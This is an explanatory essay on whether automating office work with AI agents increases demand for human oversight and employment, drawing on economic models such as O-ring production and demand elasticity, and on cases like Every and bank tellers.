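# The argument that automation raises demand for human oversight of AI agents, and how far it has held up

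## What the argument claims and who makes it

Since about 2025, companies have been handing whole pieces of office work to AI systems, and a common forecast is that people will have less to do as a result. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review of the forecasts for the Carnegie Endowment, Teddy Tawil (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Some economists, computer scientists and company founders argue instead that an AI system working on its own still needs people to direct and check it, so more automation means more human work of that kind, and perhaps more human work overall.

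An AI agent carries out a multi-step task with little or no human input. For example, it might read a bug report, change the program, run the tests and submit the fix. Oversight is the human work of setting the task, watching the agent, checking its output and taking responsibility for the result.

Researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) applies it to people who reduce a system's risks, usually while the system is running, and excludes those who merely use it. The wider meaning works better for a question about hours of labour. An agent that no longer stops for approval at every step interrupts its user less, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that someone then has to decide in advance what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation, and afterwards validate the result and repair unintended effects. If we counted only the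 minutes people spend watching, we would record a fall in oversight when some of the work had just moved to before and after the run.

In economics, a machine complements labour if it raises the value of human work, and substitutes for labour if it takes that work's place. The same machine can do both to one person. An agent that drafts contracts takes over a lawyer's drafting, but it may also raise the value of the lawyer's judgement about which clauses a client needs, since each hour of that judgement now goes into more contracts. The economists in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) hope for tools that make experts better at their work, and worry that incentives and business habits will favour tools that replace them. Oversight is one kind of work that might become more valuable.

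### Narayanan and Kapoor: work turns into control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict that as more physical and mental tasks become open to automation, a growing percentage of jobs and tasks will have to do with controlling AI. They made the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They also expect more work specifying tasks, which they say could count as part of control. They note that anyone who has outsourced a software project knows how much of the effort goes into saying exactly what the product should do. They compare AI with electricity, expect its economic effects to take decades, and describe what they consider the median outcome without putting probabilities on it.

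They cite factory work as a precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs involved manual labour. Machines gradually took over more of it, and people in factories now monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and deal with breakdowns, along with some tasks that still need human dexterity or thought. This is decent support for a claim about what kind of work people will do, but it doesn't show how many people will do it.

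Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will pay for this control mostly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Regulation can add to the pressure. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo deployed cautiously and came out ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. This example favours their argument because a crash is public, can injure people and can lead a regulator to take the operator off the road, whereas an error deep in a market research report may never be discovered.

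*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an economic version of the argument that is more pessimistic about whether firms will supply oversight. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and does not fall in the same way. Human capacity to verify therefore becomes the limit on growth. That would seem to favor human overseers, but the paper calls the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, unstable, partly because it becomes rational for a firm to deploy unverified agents when the firm keeps the gains and others carry much of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in older industries, where meatpacking and steamboat firms skimped on safety for as long as they could push the cost onto others, until regulation stopped them.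 The market will therefore supply oversight where whoever skips the check also bears the loss from a mistake, and people disagree about how much of the economy meets that condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor also regard human approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight. If a person must review and approve each decision, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the person starts approving decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer less extreme methods. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour, and circuit breakers can halt it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

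Later versions of the argument make stronger claims. The essay referred to a growing percentage of tasks being about specification and AI control, while Narayanan's slides for the World Bank predict that most future tasks will be. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan compares the knowledge worker to a crane operator, who stays in control of the machine while it does the heavy lifting. By October, Unger and Narayanan (2026) had qualified the argument. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, they treat AI that works with people as something developers have to choose to build, and they think too much AI research currently aims to replace people instead.

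### Shipper: evidence from one company

Dan Shipper came to a similar view while running Every, a company he co-founded that publishes writing about AI and sells AI software. He made the case in *After Automation*, an essay Every published in May 2026.

Shipper argues that language models learn from work people have already finished, such as code, prose and support tickets, and make that competence available to people who never had it. At Every, operations staff now submit code and marketers make video thumbnails. But in this account, everyone uses the same models, often without much thought, so the results look alike, fit no particular situation very well and lose value. Customers then want work that does fit, which requires an expert who understands the current situation. Shipper expects this need to remain even when AI is far more capable, because a person will still set the goal. So engineers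 review the code from operations, designers improve the marketers' thumbnails, and other experts build the review queues and rules that make many amateur first attempts usable.

Another reason is that agents need maintenance. Every first gave each employee a personal agent, then moved back to shared ones because the personal agents went stale when their owners gave up on them. A team of engineers now maintains the shared agents. One automation that makes slide decks has grown to 24 skills (packaged instructions for the agent) and 18 scripts, and costs $62 in model usage per deck.

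Shipper's main evidence is headcount. In *We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount*, an interview about the essay, Shipper says that Every has grown from four people in the days of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to around 30. Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief* reports that the staff doubled from about 15 over the past year, while the company was automating everything it could.

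The essay also gives figures for Fin, the agent in Every's customer service software. In one week of May 2026, Fin took part in 65 per cent of 202 support conversations and closed 81 of them, 40.1 per cent of the total, without a human. Every's customer service manager now spends less time on basic tickets and more on complex cases and on building the system that answers the rest. The conversations closed without a human are slightly at odds with the essay's section heading "Every agent needs a human". People still built and maintained the system, but that is a much weaker kind of oversight than reading each reply.

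Every is also an unusual company to generalise from. In a plan from September 2025, Every (2025) reported 15 full-time employees and recurring revenue of about $1.2 million a year, which had grown by an average of 15 per cent a month over three months. If that pace had held until the essay came out, revenue would have roughly tripled while the staff doubled. A firm growing that fast would probably hire regardless of the tools it used. Every also sells AI apps, writing about AI and training in how to use AI, so its customer base grows with interest in the technology. Shipper conceded to Platformer that part of the hiring happened because the company is growing, and also said that a single engineer can now run an entire software product. That means fewer people per product but more products, so the hiring reflects demand for Every's products as much as a need for oversight.

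In the interview, Brandon Gell, Every's chief operating officer, pressed Shipper on whether the thesis would hold in a mature business of 8,000 or 10,000 people. The software company ClickUp had just cut around 22 per cent of its workforce, by Gell's estimate. Shipper replied that companies in difficulty lay people off and then blame AI, and that large firms will have to reorganise. That may be true of particular layoffs, but it gives no reason to expect a mature firm to need more people. The essay does limit its argument to expert knowledge work rather than all jobs. In a shorter statement for Every's November 2026 conference, *After automation*, Shipper promises "more human work than ever" without this caveat.

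### Three claims that come apart

The argument can be split into three claims. The need claim is that agents do useful work only if people direct and check them. The oversight claim is that people spend more total hours on oversight as agents take over more work. The employment claim is that oversight and the other work left to people keep total demand for labour in the affected occupation from falling.

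The need claim is the least controversial, at least for now. Even the forecasters whom Tawil calls "the alarmed" expect employers, in the short term, to keep teams of people who direct agents and verify their output. But very little follows from the need claim. In Tawil's stylised example, four checkout kiosks replace four cashiers and one employee oversees the kiosks. Three of the four jobs are gone, yet the need claim holds because the kiosks need that employee, and the oversight claim holds because hours of oversight have risen from zero to a full-time job.

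People still offer evidence for one claim as if it settled another. Shipper's examples of stale agents and laborious slide decks show that agents need people, but his essay's subtitle is about the amount of human work. Every's headcount is evidence about employment, but only at one firm, and it doesn't show how many of the new hours go to oversight. Narayanan's keynote moves from the crane operator, a point about the content of jobs, to growth in the number of bank tellers and radiologists, a point about demand. The tellers in his example were doing work that cash machines couldn't do, rather than supervising the machines.

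### Counting the hours

A simple piece of accounting keeps the claims apart:

oversight hours = units of agent work × share checked × human time per check

The time per check has to include everything a person does for that unit of work, from writing the instructions to repairing the result. It also has to include time spent maintaining the agent, divided across the agent's output. Fifty hours of maintenance adds half an hour per report if the agent produces 100 reports, but only three minutes if it produces 1,000.

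Suppose a consultancy writes 100 reports a year and each takes a person 10 hours, for a total of 1,000 hours, none of it spent overseeing agents. If agents write the reports instead and a person spends one hour overseeing each, oversight rises from zero to 100 hours, which is consistent with the oversight claim, but total human work falls by 900 hours. The firm would need more human time than before only if it sold more than 1,000 reports a year, ten times as many as it did originally. If people check only one report in five, oversight averages 12 minutes per report and the threshold rises to 5,000 reports.

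This is a problem for the more optimistic reading of Narayanan and Kapoor. The consultancy fulfils their prediction, since all the human work on reports is now control and none of it was before, yet nine-tenths of the hours have disappeared. The methods they favour, such as monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, are practical because they lower the share of output that people check. But the lower that share, the more output has to grow before total hours recover.

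A survey described by IT Brief UK gives rough figures for how much oversight people do now. The research institute of Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. The workers believed that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they also reported spending 6.4 hours a week giving the systems context, supervising results and fixing mistakes. Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management and co-author of the study, says in Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people don't realise how much time they put into the tools to get the savings they claim. If the 11 hours are a gross figure, the net saving is about 4.6 hours. All of this is self-reported, and Glean has some interest in reporting the problem because it sells a remedy. Still, the result looks like the consultancy's on a smaller scale,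 with more oversight but less total work on the tasks that AI touches. It is less clear what became of the time saved, since only 13 per cent of the workers said that AI had significantly improved their organisation's performance.

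## Why the tasks left to people can become more valuable

AI may cut the total hours in a job, as it seems to have done for the workers in Glean's survey, and still make each remaining hour worth more. Firms would then have a reason to pay more for those hours, and perhaps to buy more of them. Economists have a fairly well-developed theory of when this happens, probably the best theoretical support for the employment claim. But the theory applies to any task that machines do badly, and oversight is only one of the tasks that might qualify.

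### Jobs as sets of tasks

Machines rarely take over a whole job at once, so economists who study automation look at the tasks within it. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of a shirt company that needs design, knitting, processing, accounting and sales, and can use people or machines for each.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses this framework to separate several effects of automation on the demand for labour. When a machine takes over a task people used to do, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). If the machine also makes production cheaper, output may grow, and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Innovation can also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect). Directing and checking AI agents would be such a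 task.

New tasks don't always arrive fast enough to make up for the ones that are automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from industry data that US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity growth slowed. In a survey of the empirical literature, Restrepo finds wide qualitative support for the displacement effect. So even if oversight is a real new task, it may not create enough work to offset the losses.

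Automation can also make existing tasks more valuable. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that this generally happens to the tasks machines can't take over, because most work needs several inputs that can't replace one another. For example, technical mastery doesn't remove the need for judgement, so making one more productive usually makes the other more valuable.

Autor doesn't think workers always benefit from automation. Someone who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will generally earn less as construction becomes more automated. Even people who have the right skill may gain little if many others have it too. Autor cites a study by Hsieh and Moretti in which rising house prices drew so many Americans into becoming estate agents that the agents' average earnings didn't rise. Likewise, if most office workers can learn to supervise an AI agent in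 a few weeks, that work won't pay much, however essential it is.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

Autor's main illustration comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which models production where a mistake in any one task can ruin the whole product. The title refers to the cheap rubber seals in the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because one of them failed.

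In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. The quality of the work on each task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives it, on average. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in 20, or one who always takes 5 per cent off the value. Leaving capital aside, the value of the product is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Small differences in quality therefore compound quickly. If a product takes ten tasks and each has a quality of 0.95, it keeps about 60 per cent of its maximum value. At 0.99 it keeps about 90 per cent. Quantity also can't substitute for quality in Kremer's model, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

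Because the task qualities are multiplied, better work on one task also raises the return to better work on the others. If nine of the ten tasks have a quality of 0.9, raising the tenth from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.04 to the value of the product. If the other nine have a quality of 0.99, the same improvement adds about 0.09. An agent that gets better at the routine parts of a project can therefore more than double the value of having a person get the last part right.

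Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can throw out a defective item before anyone spends more work on it. The most skilled workers then work at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys something more valuable. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. This is a reasonable case for putting a person at the end of an agent's run, but in the model the last stage goes to whoever is best at it, so a machine would get it if the machine were better.

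It is unclear how much real work is like this. Imas and a co-author point out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a cook can't skip part of a recipe. Similarly, a program that only partly works may be useless, but a market research report with one weak paragraph still has most of its value.

### Gans and Goldfarb: what workers do with the freed time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. How well the worker does each task depends on how much time they spend on it. The firm can rent a machine to do any of the tasks at a fixed quality, and the worker then spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

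In the version of the model that Imas sets out, the quality of a task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. To illustrate, a worker might spend a fifth of the day on each of five tasks and produce output worth 100. The firm can rent machines that do any of the tasks as well as the worker did in that time. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has a quarter of the day for each of the other four, so the quality of each rises by 25 per cent. These gains multiply, and output rises to 244. Automating two tasks raises it to 463, and automating three raises it to 625.

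Automating a fourth task would lower output to 500. With two tasks left, the worker spends half the day on each and does them two and a half times as well as the machine could. Automating one of them would double the time for the other, but output would rise only if the machine did its task more than 25 per cent better than the worker did in a fifth of the day. For the first three tasks, matching what the worker did in a fifth of the day was enough to raise output.

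The machine doesn't have to match the worker's old standard for output to rise. If machines take over k of the n tasks, output rises whenever

machine quality > worker's earlier quality × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

In the five-task job, automating one task raises output as long as the machine's work is more than 41 per cent as good as the worker's was. If three of the five tasks are automated, the threshold is 54 per cent.

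Firms may also automate several tasks at once. Suppose each machine in the example costs 160. Automating one task adds only 144 to output, so it isn't worthwhile, but automating two adds 363 at a cost of 320. If the machines were 95 per cent as good as the worker, no number of them would pay for themselves, but at 96 per cent two of them would. Adoption can therefore jump after a small improvement in the technology, and a firm that has automated nothing may be close to automating a large part of a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also predicts that tasks will be automated in groups, but derives this from which steps are next to each other in a workflow.

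Labour income can rise while this happens, because the worker's remaining tasks now determine the value of a bigger product. The paper shows only that such a rise is possible under partial automation, and a worker's income can rise even as labour's share of a much larger total falls. This is a weaker result than the economics blog Marginal Revolution suggested when it took the paper as one more sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

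The focus effect also depends heavily on the assumption about time. A lawyer who spends five times as long on a client's strategy will probably improve it, but surely not fivefold, and the faster the returns to extra time diminish, the smaller the focus effect. In the model, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks for the same product. An employer might instead use that time to have one person supervise several agents, in which case each agent's work gets no more attention than before.

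We also can't assume that tasks complement each other in every workplace. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, finds that whether they do depends on information frictions, which arise when one side of a contract knows things the other doesn't. Tasks can become complements when these frictions are large, but when they are small, tasks are substitutes, and automating one reduces the surplus that workers generate.

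### Why adding up exposed tasks misleads

Gans and Goldfarb draw a practical conclusion about exposure scores, which estimate how many of a job's tasks AI could affect. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. It counts a task as directly exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. It estimates that around 80 per cent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent at least half.

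As Imas stresses, Eloundou and colleagues were clear that exposure measures where AI could be involved in a job, not how much of the job will disappear. Many readers still take it as a measure of how much will disappear. Gans and Goldfarb argue that scores which simply add up exposed tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks are complements. In the five-task example, such a score would be 60 per cent once machines had taken over three tasks, but the firm still needs the worker for the other two, and the worker now does them better.

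The same exposure scores can also understate the danger to a job. Imas compares a management consultant, whose work combines research, analysis, presentations, client relationships and other tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose work is mostly driving. The consultant has the higher exposure score, but a machine that drives reliably would do nearly all of the driver's job. Firms also have a stronger incentive to build that machine than to automate one of the consultant's tasks. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains much more when that task is the last one keeping a person in the job than when 19 others remain.

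Exposure scores still give some indication of where demand is weakening. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of them, reports a 6.1 per cent decline in job postings for high-exposure occupations. But according to the review, which tasks a firm automates matters as much as how many, and the standard scores don't capture which tasks are automated.

### What happens when the machine catches up

The argument so far assumes that AI gets no better at the task left to people, the bottleneck whose quality limits the value of everything else. But AI that improves at routine tasks will often improve at the bottleneck task too.

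To see what difference this makes, take another illustrative example, in which output is the product of three task qualities. A machine does two of the tasks at quality q. A person does the third perfectly, at quality 1, while the machine would do it at quality q. With the person, output is q². If the machine does everything, output is q³. The person therefore adds

q² − q³ = q²(1 − q)

The last column of the table shows a different case, in which the machine stays at 0.5 on the third task no matter how good it gets at the other two.

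| Machine quality (q) | Output, machine alone | Output with the person | Person adds | Person adds if the machine stays at 0.5 on the third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2/3 | 0.296 | 0.444 | 0.148 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.081 | 0.405 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.0098 | 0.490 |

At first the person becomes more valuable as the machine improves, because less of their good work on the third task is wasted on a product that is flawed elsewhere. Their contribution peaks at about 0.148, when q is two-thirds. After that, the machine's improvement on the third task outweighs this effect, and when q is 0.99 the person adds less than a tenth of what they added at 0.5. If the machine stays at 0.5 on the third task while improving on the others, the person's contribution keeps rising towards 0.5. The optimistic conclusion therefore holds only if machines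 keep lagging at the bottleneck task.

The peak comes later in jobs with more tasks. If a machine does nine of ten tasks, the person adds about 0.001 when q is 0.5. That contribution grows until q reaches 0.9, then falls by about three-quarters by the time q is 0.99. Someone in such a job could see their work become steadily more valuable for years as AI improves, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the trend will continue. A reader commenting on Imas's article predicts a similarly abrupt change because of firms' incentives, since they may leave a complex job alone until only one task prevents them from automating it completely.

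The table also shows why pay may rise less than output. Between q = 0.5 and q = 2/3, output with the person rises by 0.194, but the person's contribution rises by only 0.023. Most of the improvement would have happened without them, which limits how much of it they can bargain for. Gans raises the same problem in the July 2026 article *The Last Ten Per Cent*, arguing that once full automation becomes a credible threat, the worker's contribution may still be growing while the employer's alternative to hiring them improves.

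The lag remained in mid-2026, according to Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. In a July article for *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports McCrory's finding that no job in the US Labor Department's O*NET database has all of its tasks handled by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and his view that complex work still depends on people to direct the systems and catch their errors. This is good evidence for the need claim at the time, but it doesn't show that the lag will last or that the tasks Claude doesn't yet handle are the ones that limit the value of the job.

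People might keep an income from work even if the set of tasks that need them shrinks towards nothing. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the shrinking set of human tasks pushes labour income down, while better tools and more capital can push up what the remaining work earns. Whether labour income collapses depends on which effect is stronger, and the model doesn't guarantee either outcome.

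### Which tasks go: wages against employment

Even when the remaining tasks become more valuable, fewer people may do them. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) compares two clerical occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving that requires training. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. The two occupations would get similar exposure scores.

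Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their average wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson explain this through the supply of qualified people. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and they can command a higher wage. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and the wage falls. They tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, measuring expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were.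 Wages and employment moved in opposite directions, as predicted.

This result concerns the kind of task that disappears. The number of tasks has a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson concede that there is another possible explanation for the accounting clerks. The remaining clerks may have become so productive that customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to price.

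An agent that drafts contracts may make an experienced lawyer's judgement more valuable, but a junior who can draft and can't yet make the difficult judgements no longer qualifies for the job. The need claim then holds and the work pays well, but the employment claim may still fail. AI can also lower the expertise a task requires. At Every, operations staff now submit code, which used to take an engineer's training, while the engineers who review that code need at least as much expertise as before.

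### Amodei's last 10 per cent

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, whose warnings about entry-level jobs had helped set off the debate, gave a more hopeful account at an Anthropic event for the financial industry. If AI automates 90 per cent of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10 per cent expands to fill the working day and makes people about ten times as productive. He credited the idea to Imas and to Torsten Slok, an economist at Apollo Global Management (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a big disruption. By June, he was arguing that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

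The consultants in the earlier example could use a tenfold gain to write ten times as many reports, if their firm can sell them, or they could write the same number and spend the time saved on the part that AI can't do. The second option is the focus mechanism, and it needs clients who value the improvement enough to pay for it. Amodei said companies face a similar choice between doing the same with fewer resources and doing more with the same resources, and that doing more takes creativity.

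Gans replied to the remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. A lawyer freed from reviewing routine documents might spend more time on a client's aims and strategy, and the remaining 10 per cent could then be the bottleneck that determines how good the service is. But there might instead be less legal work and fewer lawyers needed. Gans doesn't think we can tell which will happen from an exposure score. We would need to know whether the remaining tasks are bottlenecks and whether more attention improves them.

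Firms can also regroup tasks into different jobs, a possibility that models with fixed occupations miss. Gans imagines a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while a technical employee handles quality assurance and the governance of AI models. If AI starts reading the images, the hospital could combine consultation and model governance in one job or leave them with two specialists. In the second arrangement, oversight of the AI becomes more important, but the radiologist does none of it. Growth in oversight therefore doesn't necessarily help the people whose tasks were automated, since the overseers may be different people with different skills. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans shows that ignoring such changes can bias estimates of AI's effects in either direction. To avoid that bias, researchers would have to measure how firms regroup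 tasks.

Payroll data may also miss some of the change. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation and routine debugging, then spends the time saved refining a tool they enjoy working on. Their wage and paid hours stay the same, though their tasks have changed and they may work longer. Similar changes could explain part of the saved time that Glean's respondents reported but their organisations mostly didn't notice.

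Gans expects judgement to remain a bottleneck in professional services, medicine and management, so the focus mechanism could still operate there. In clerical work, Gans expects automation to displace workers more directly. Gans thinks software and finance firms may quickly split oversight, client work and technical execution into separate jobs. How many people they then employ in each job will also depend on how much more customers buy when the service gets cheaper or better.

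## Cheaper output and growing demand: bank tellers and radiologists

The consultancy whose agents write its reports has to sell ten times as many reports to need as much human time as before. The employment claim depends on this kind of growth. Supporters of the argument often cite bank tellers, who kept their jobs for decades after cash machines arrived, and radiologists, who are still in demand ten years after a famous forecast that AI would replace them. Narayanan used both examples in the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published.

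### How much demand has to grow

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If we assume for simplicity that the elasticity is the same at every price, cutting the price to a fifth multiplies the quantity bought by 5 raised to the power of the elasticity. The quantity grows fivefold if the elasticity is 1 and 25-fold if it is 2.

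Suppose labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price equal to cost. If a unit takes h hours at an hourly wage w, its price is w × h, and the quantity sold is proportional to (w × h)^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity. Multiplying by the hours per unit, and holding the wage fixed, gives

total hours = constant × h^(1 − ε)

When technology lowers h, total hours rise if ε is above 1 and fall if ε is below 1. If ε is exactly 1, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price. All of that money goes to wages, so total hours stay the same.

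Agents cost money to run, though, and this raises the bar. Say the consultants earn $50 an hour, so a report that takes 10 hours costs $500. With an agent, it takes one human hour and $50 of computing, and costs $100. The price has fallen fivefold but the human hours per report have fallen tenfold. To keep total hours level, sales have to grow tenfold:

5^ε = 10, so ε = ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43

At an elasticity of 1, clients who used to buy 100 reports a year would still spend $50,000 on them, but half of that would now pay for computing, and human hours would fall from 1,000 to 500. The table shows how much the result depends on the cost of computing.

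| Price elasticity | Human hours, computing free | Human hours, computing $50 per report | Human hours, computing $150 per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 | 224 | 158 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 1.43 | 2,690 | 1,000 | 371 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 625 |

Later savings in human time are harder to offset with extra demand. If the firm cuts oversight from an hour to 12 minutes per report, human time falls fivefold, but the price falls only from $100 to $60 because the computing still costs $50. Total hours then avoid falling only if the elasticity of demand is at least about 3.2. In general, a small saving in human time raises total hours only if the elasticity exceeds 1 divided by labour's share of the cost, or 2 when wages are half the cost.

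The same applies to oversight. The first agents create oversight work where there was none, however customers respond. After that, every improvement that lets people check less will reduce total oversight unless demand is elastic enough. Cheaper computing, by contrast, increases human work whenever it raises sales. If the computing cost fell from $50 to $5 per report while each report still took an hour of human work, the price would drop to $55, and each extra report sold would add an hour.

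The condition also assumes that customers get the savings. If the consultancy charged $250 for a report instead of $100, demand would need an elasticity of about 3.3 to keep total hours level.

A single firm can face much more elastic demand than its whole industry, because a lower price also attracts its rivals' customers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) find that AI reduces demand for the occupations most exposed to it, but that growth at the firms adopting it offsets this, so the overall effect on employment is modest. This is evidence that growth in output can protect jobs, but some of the growth may have come at the expense of firms slower to adopt AI, and that part would disappear once all firms had adopted it.

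### The Jevons paradox and saturation

When demand is elastic enough, using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. The argument about automation applies the same reasoning to human labour. Because the paradox occurs only when demand is elastic enough, citing it doesn't establish whether a particular occupation will meet that condition.

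Narayanan prefers to talk about the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Rejecting that assumption doesn't establish the employment claim. At an elasticity of 1, the consultancy's clients buy five times as many reports, but human hours still fall by half.

Demand has sometimes grown enough for employment to rise despite automation. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, while the number of factory weaving jobs increased. If labour per yard fell fiftyfold and weavers' hours didn't change much, factories must have produced more than fifty times as much cloth. The American population grew about fourteenfold over the century, so lower prices don't account for all of this growth, but they probably account for a lot of it.

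The weavers also oversaw machines. According to Bessen, coordinating work across several looms became an increasingly valuable skill, and late in the century weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' wages. For that period, weaving fits the need, oversight and employment claims better than either of the cases people usually cite.

The growth in weaving jobs eventually ended. Bessen later studied two centuries of American textile, steel and car production and found that automation at first came with more jobs because demand was highly elastic, and later with fewer because people already had most of what they wanted. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for their most pressing needs, and a price cut makes many other uses affordable. Once people have plenty of clothes, the same percentage cut sells little extra cloth, but the machines still save as much labour per yard.

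An occupation can therefore grow for decades under automation and then shrink as automation continues. In textiles, this took more than a century. If AI makes a service cheaper much faster than looms made cloth cheaper, demand for that service may saturate much sooner.

### Bank tellers

Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over some of tellers' most common tasks, such as dispensing cash and taking deposits, and American banks rapidly expanded their use of the machines from the mid-1990s. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more to compete for market share, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

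These figures imply that teller jobs fell slightly rather than grew. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each would employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 tellers each would employ 1,859, about 7 per cent fewer. Banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the number of tellers level.

National totals, which cover different years and include places outside cities, look a little better. econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) puts the number of tellers at 500,000 in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. The number of tellers thus grew by about 5 per cent over 17 years, while the population grew by around a fifth. Demand grew roughly enough to offset the labour the machines saved, which is still a better result than most people would have predicted.

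Cash machines may not be the only reason banks opened more branches. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, quotes a passage from Autor noting that deregulation, which allowed banks to have more branches, also encouraged the expansion. If banks would have opened many of those branches without cash machines, the case is weaker evidence of how demand responds to lower costs.

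Bessen also argues that the tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable. For example, machines couldn't handle many small-business needs, and a teller who got to know these customers could sell them profitable financial services. This resembles Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism, because tellers spent less time on cash and more on customers.

None of this was oversight, though. *Tellers*, a page in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook, lists duties including counting cash, accepting cheques and answering questions about accounts, but not supervising machines. The case therefore supports the idea that demand can grow enough to preserve jobs, but offers almost no support for the claim that automation raises demand for oversight.

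Then the number of tellers fell. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Official job counts are higher, presumably because they include part-time work, but they fell too. CareerPlanner's copy of an older edition of the handbook lists 502,700 jobs in 2016, and the latest edition lists 339,200 in 2025, about a third fewer. The bureau expects the number to fall another 13 per cent by 2035.

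Oks attributes the fall in teller jobs after 2010 to the smartphone. Cash machines had been widespread long before then, and banks employed about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007, so neither the machines nor the financial crisis explains the timing very well. Mobile banking let customers manage without a branch. The number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since its peak in 2009.

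The Bureau of Labor Statistics also cites branch closures and mobile deposits, but expects better machines to contribute to the decline in teller jobs too. Video kiosks let a teller in one location serve customers in several others, and newer cash machines can perform tasks such as issuing debit cards. The bureau thinks these machines will leave tellers with only the most complex tasks, so banks will need fewer tellers. Bessen had said that a similar shift towards harder tasks helped to preserve the job.

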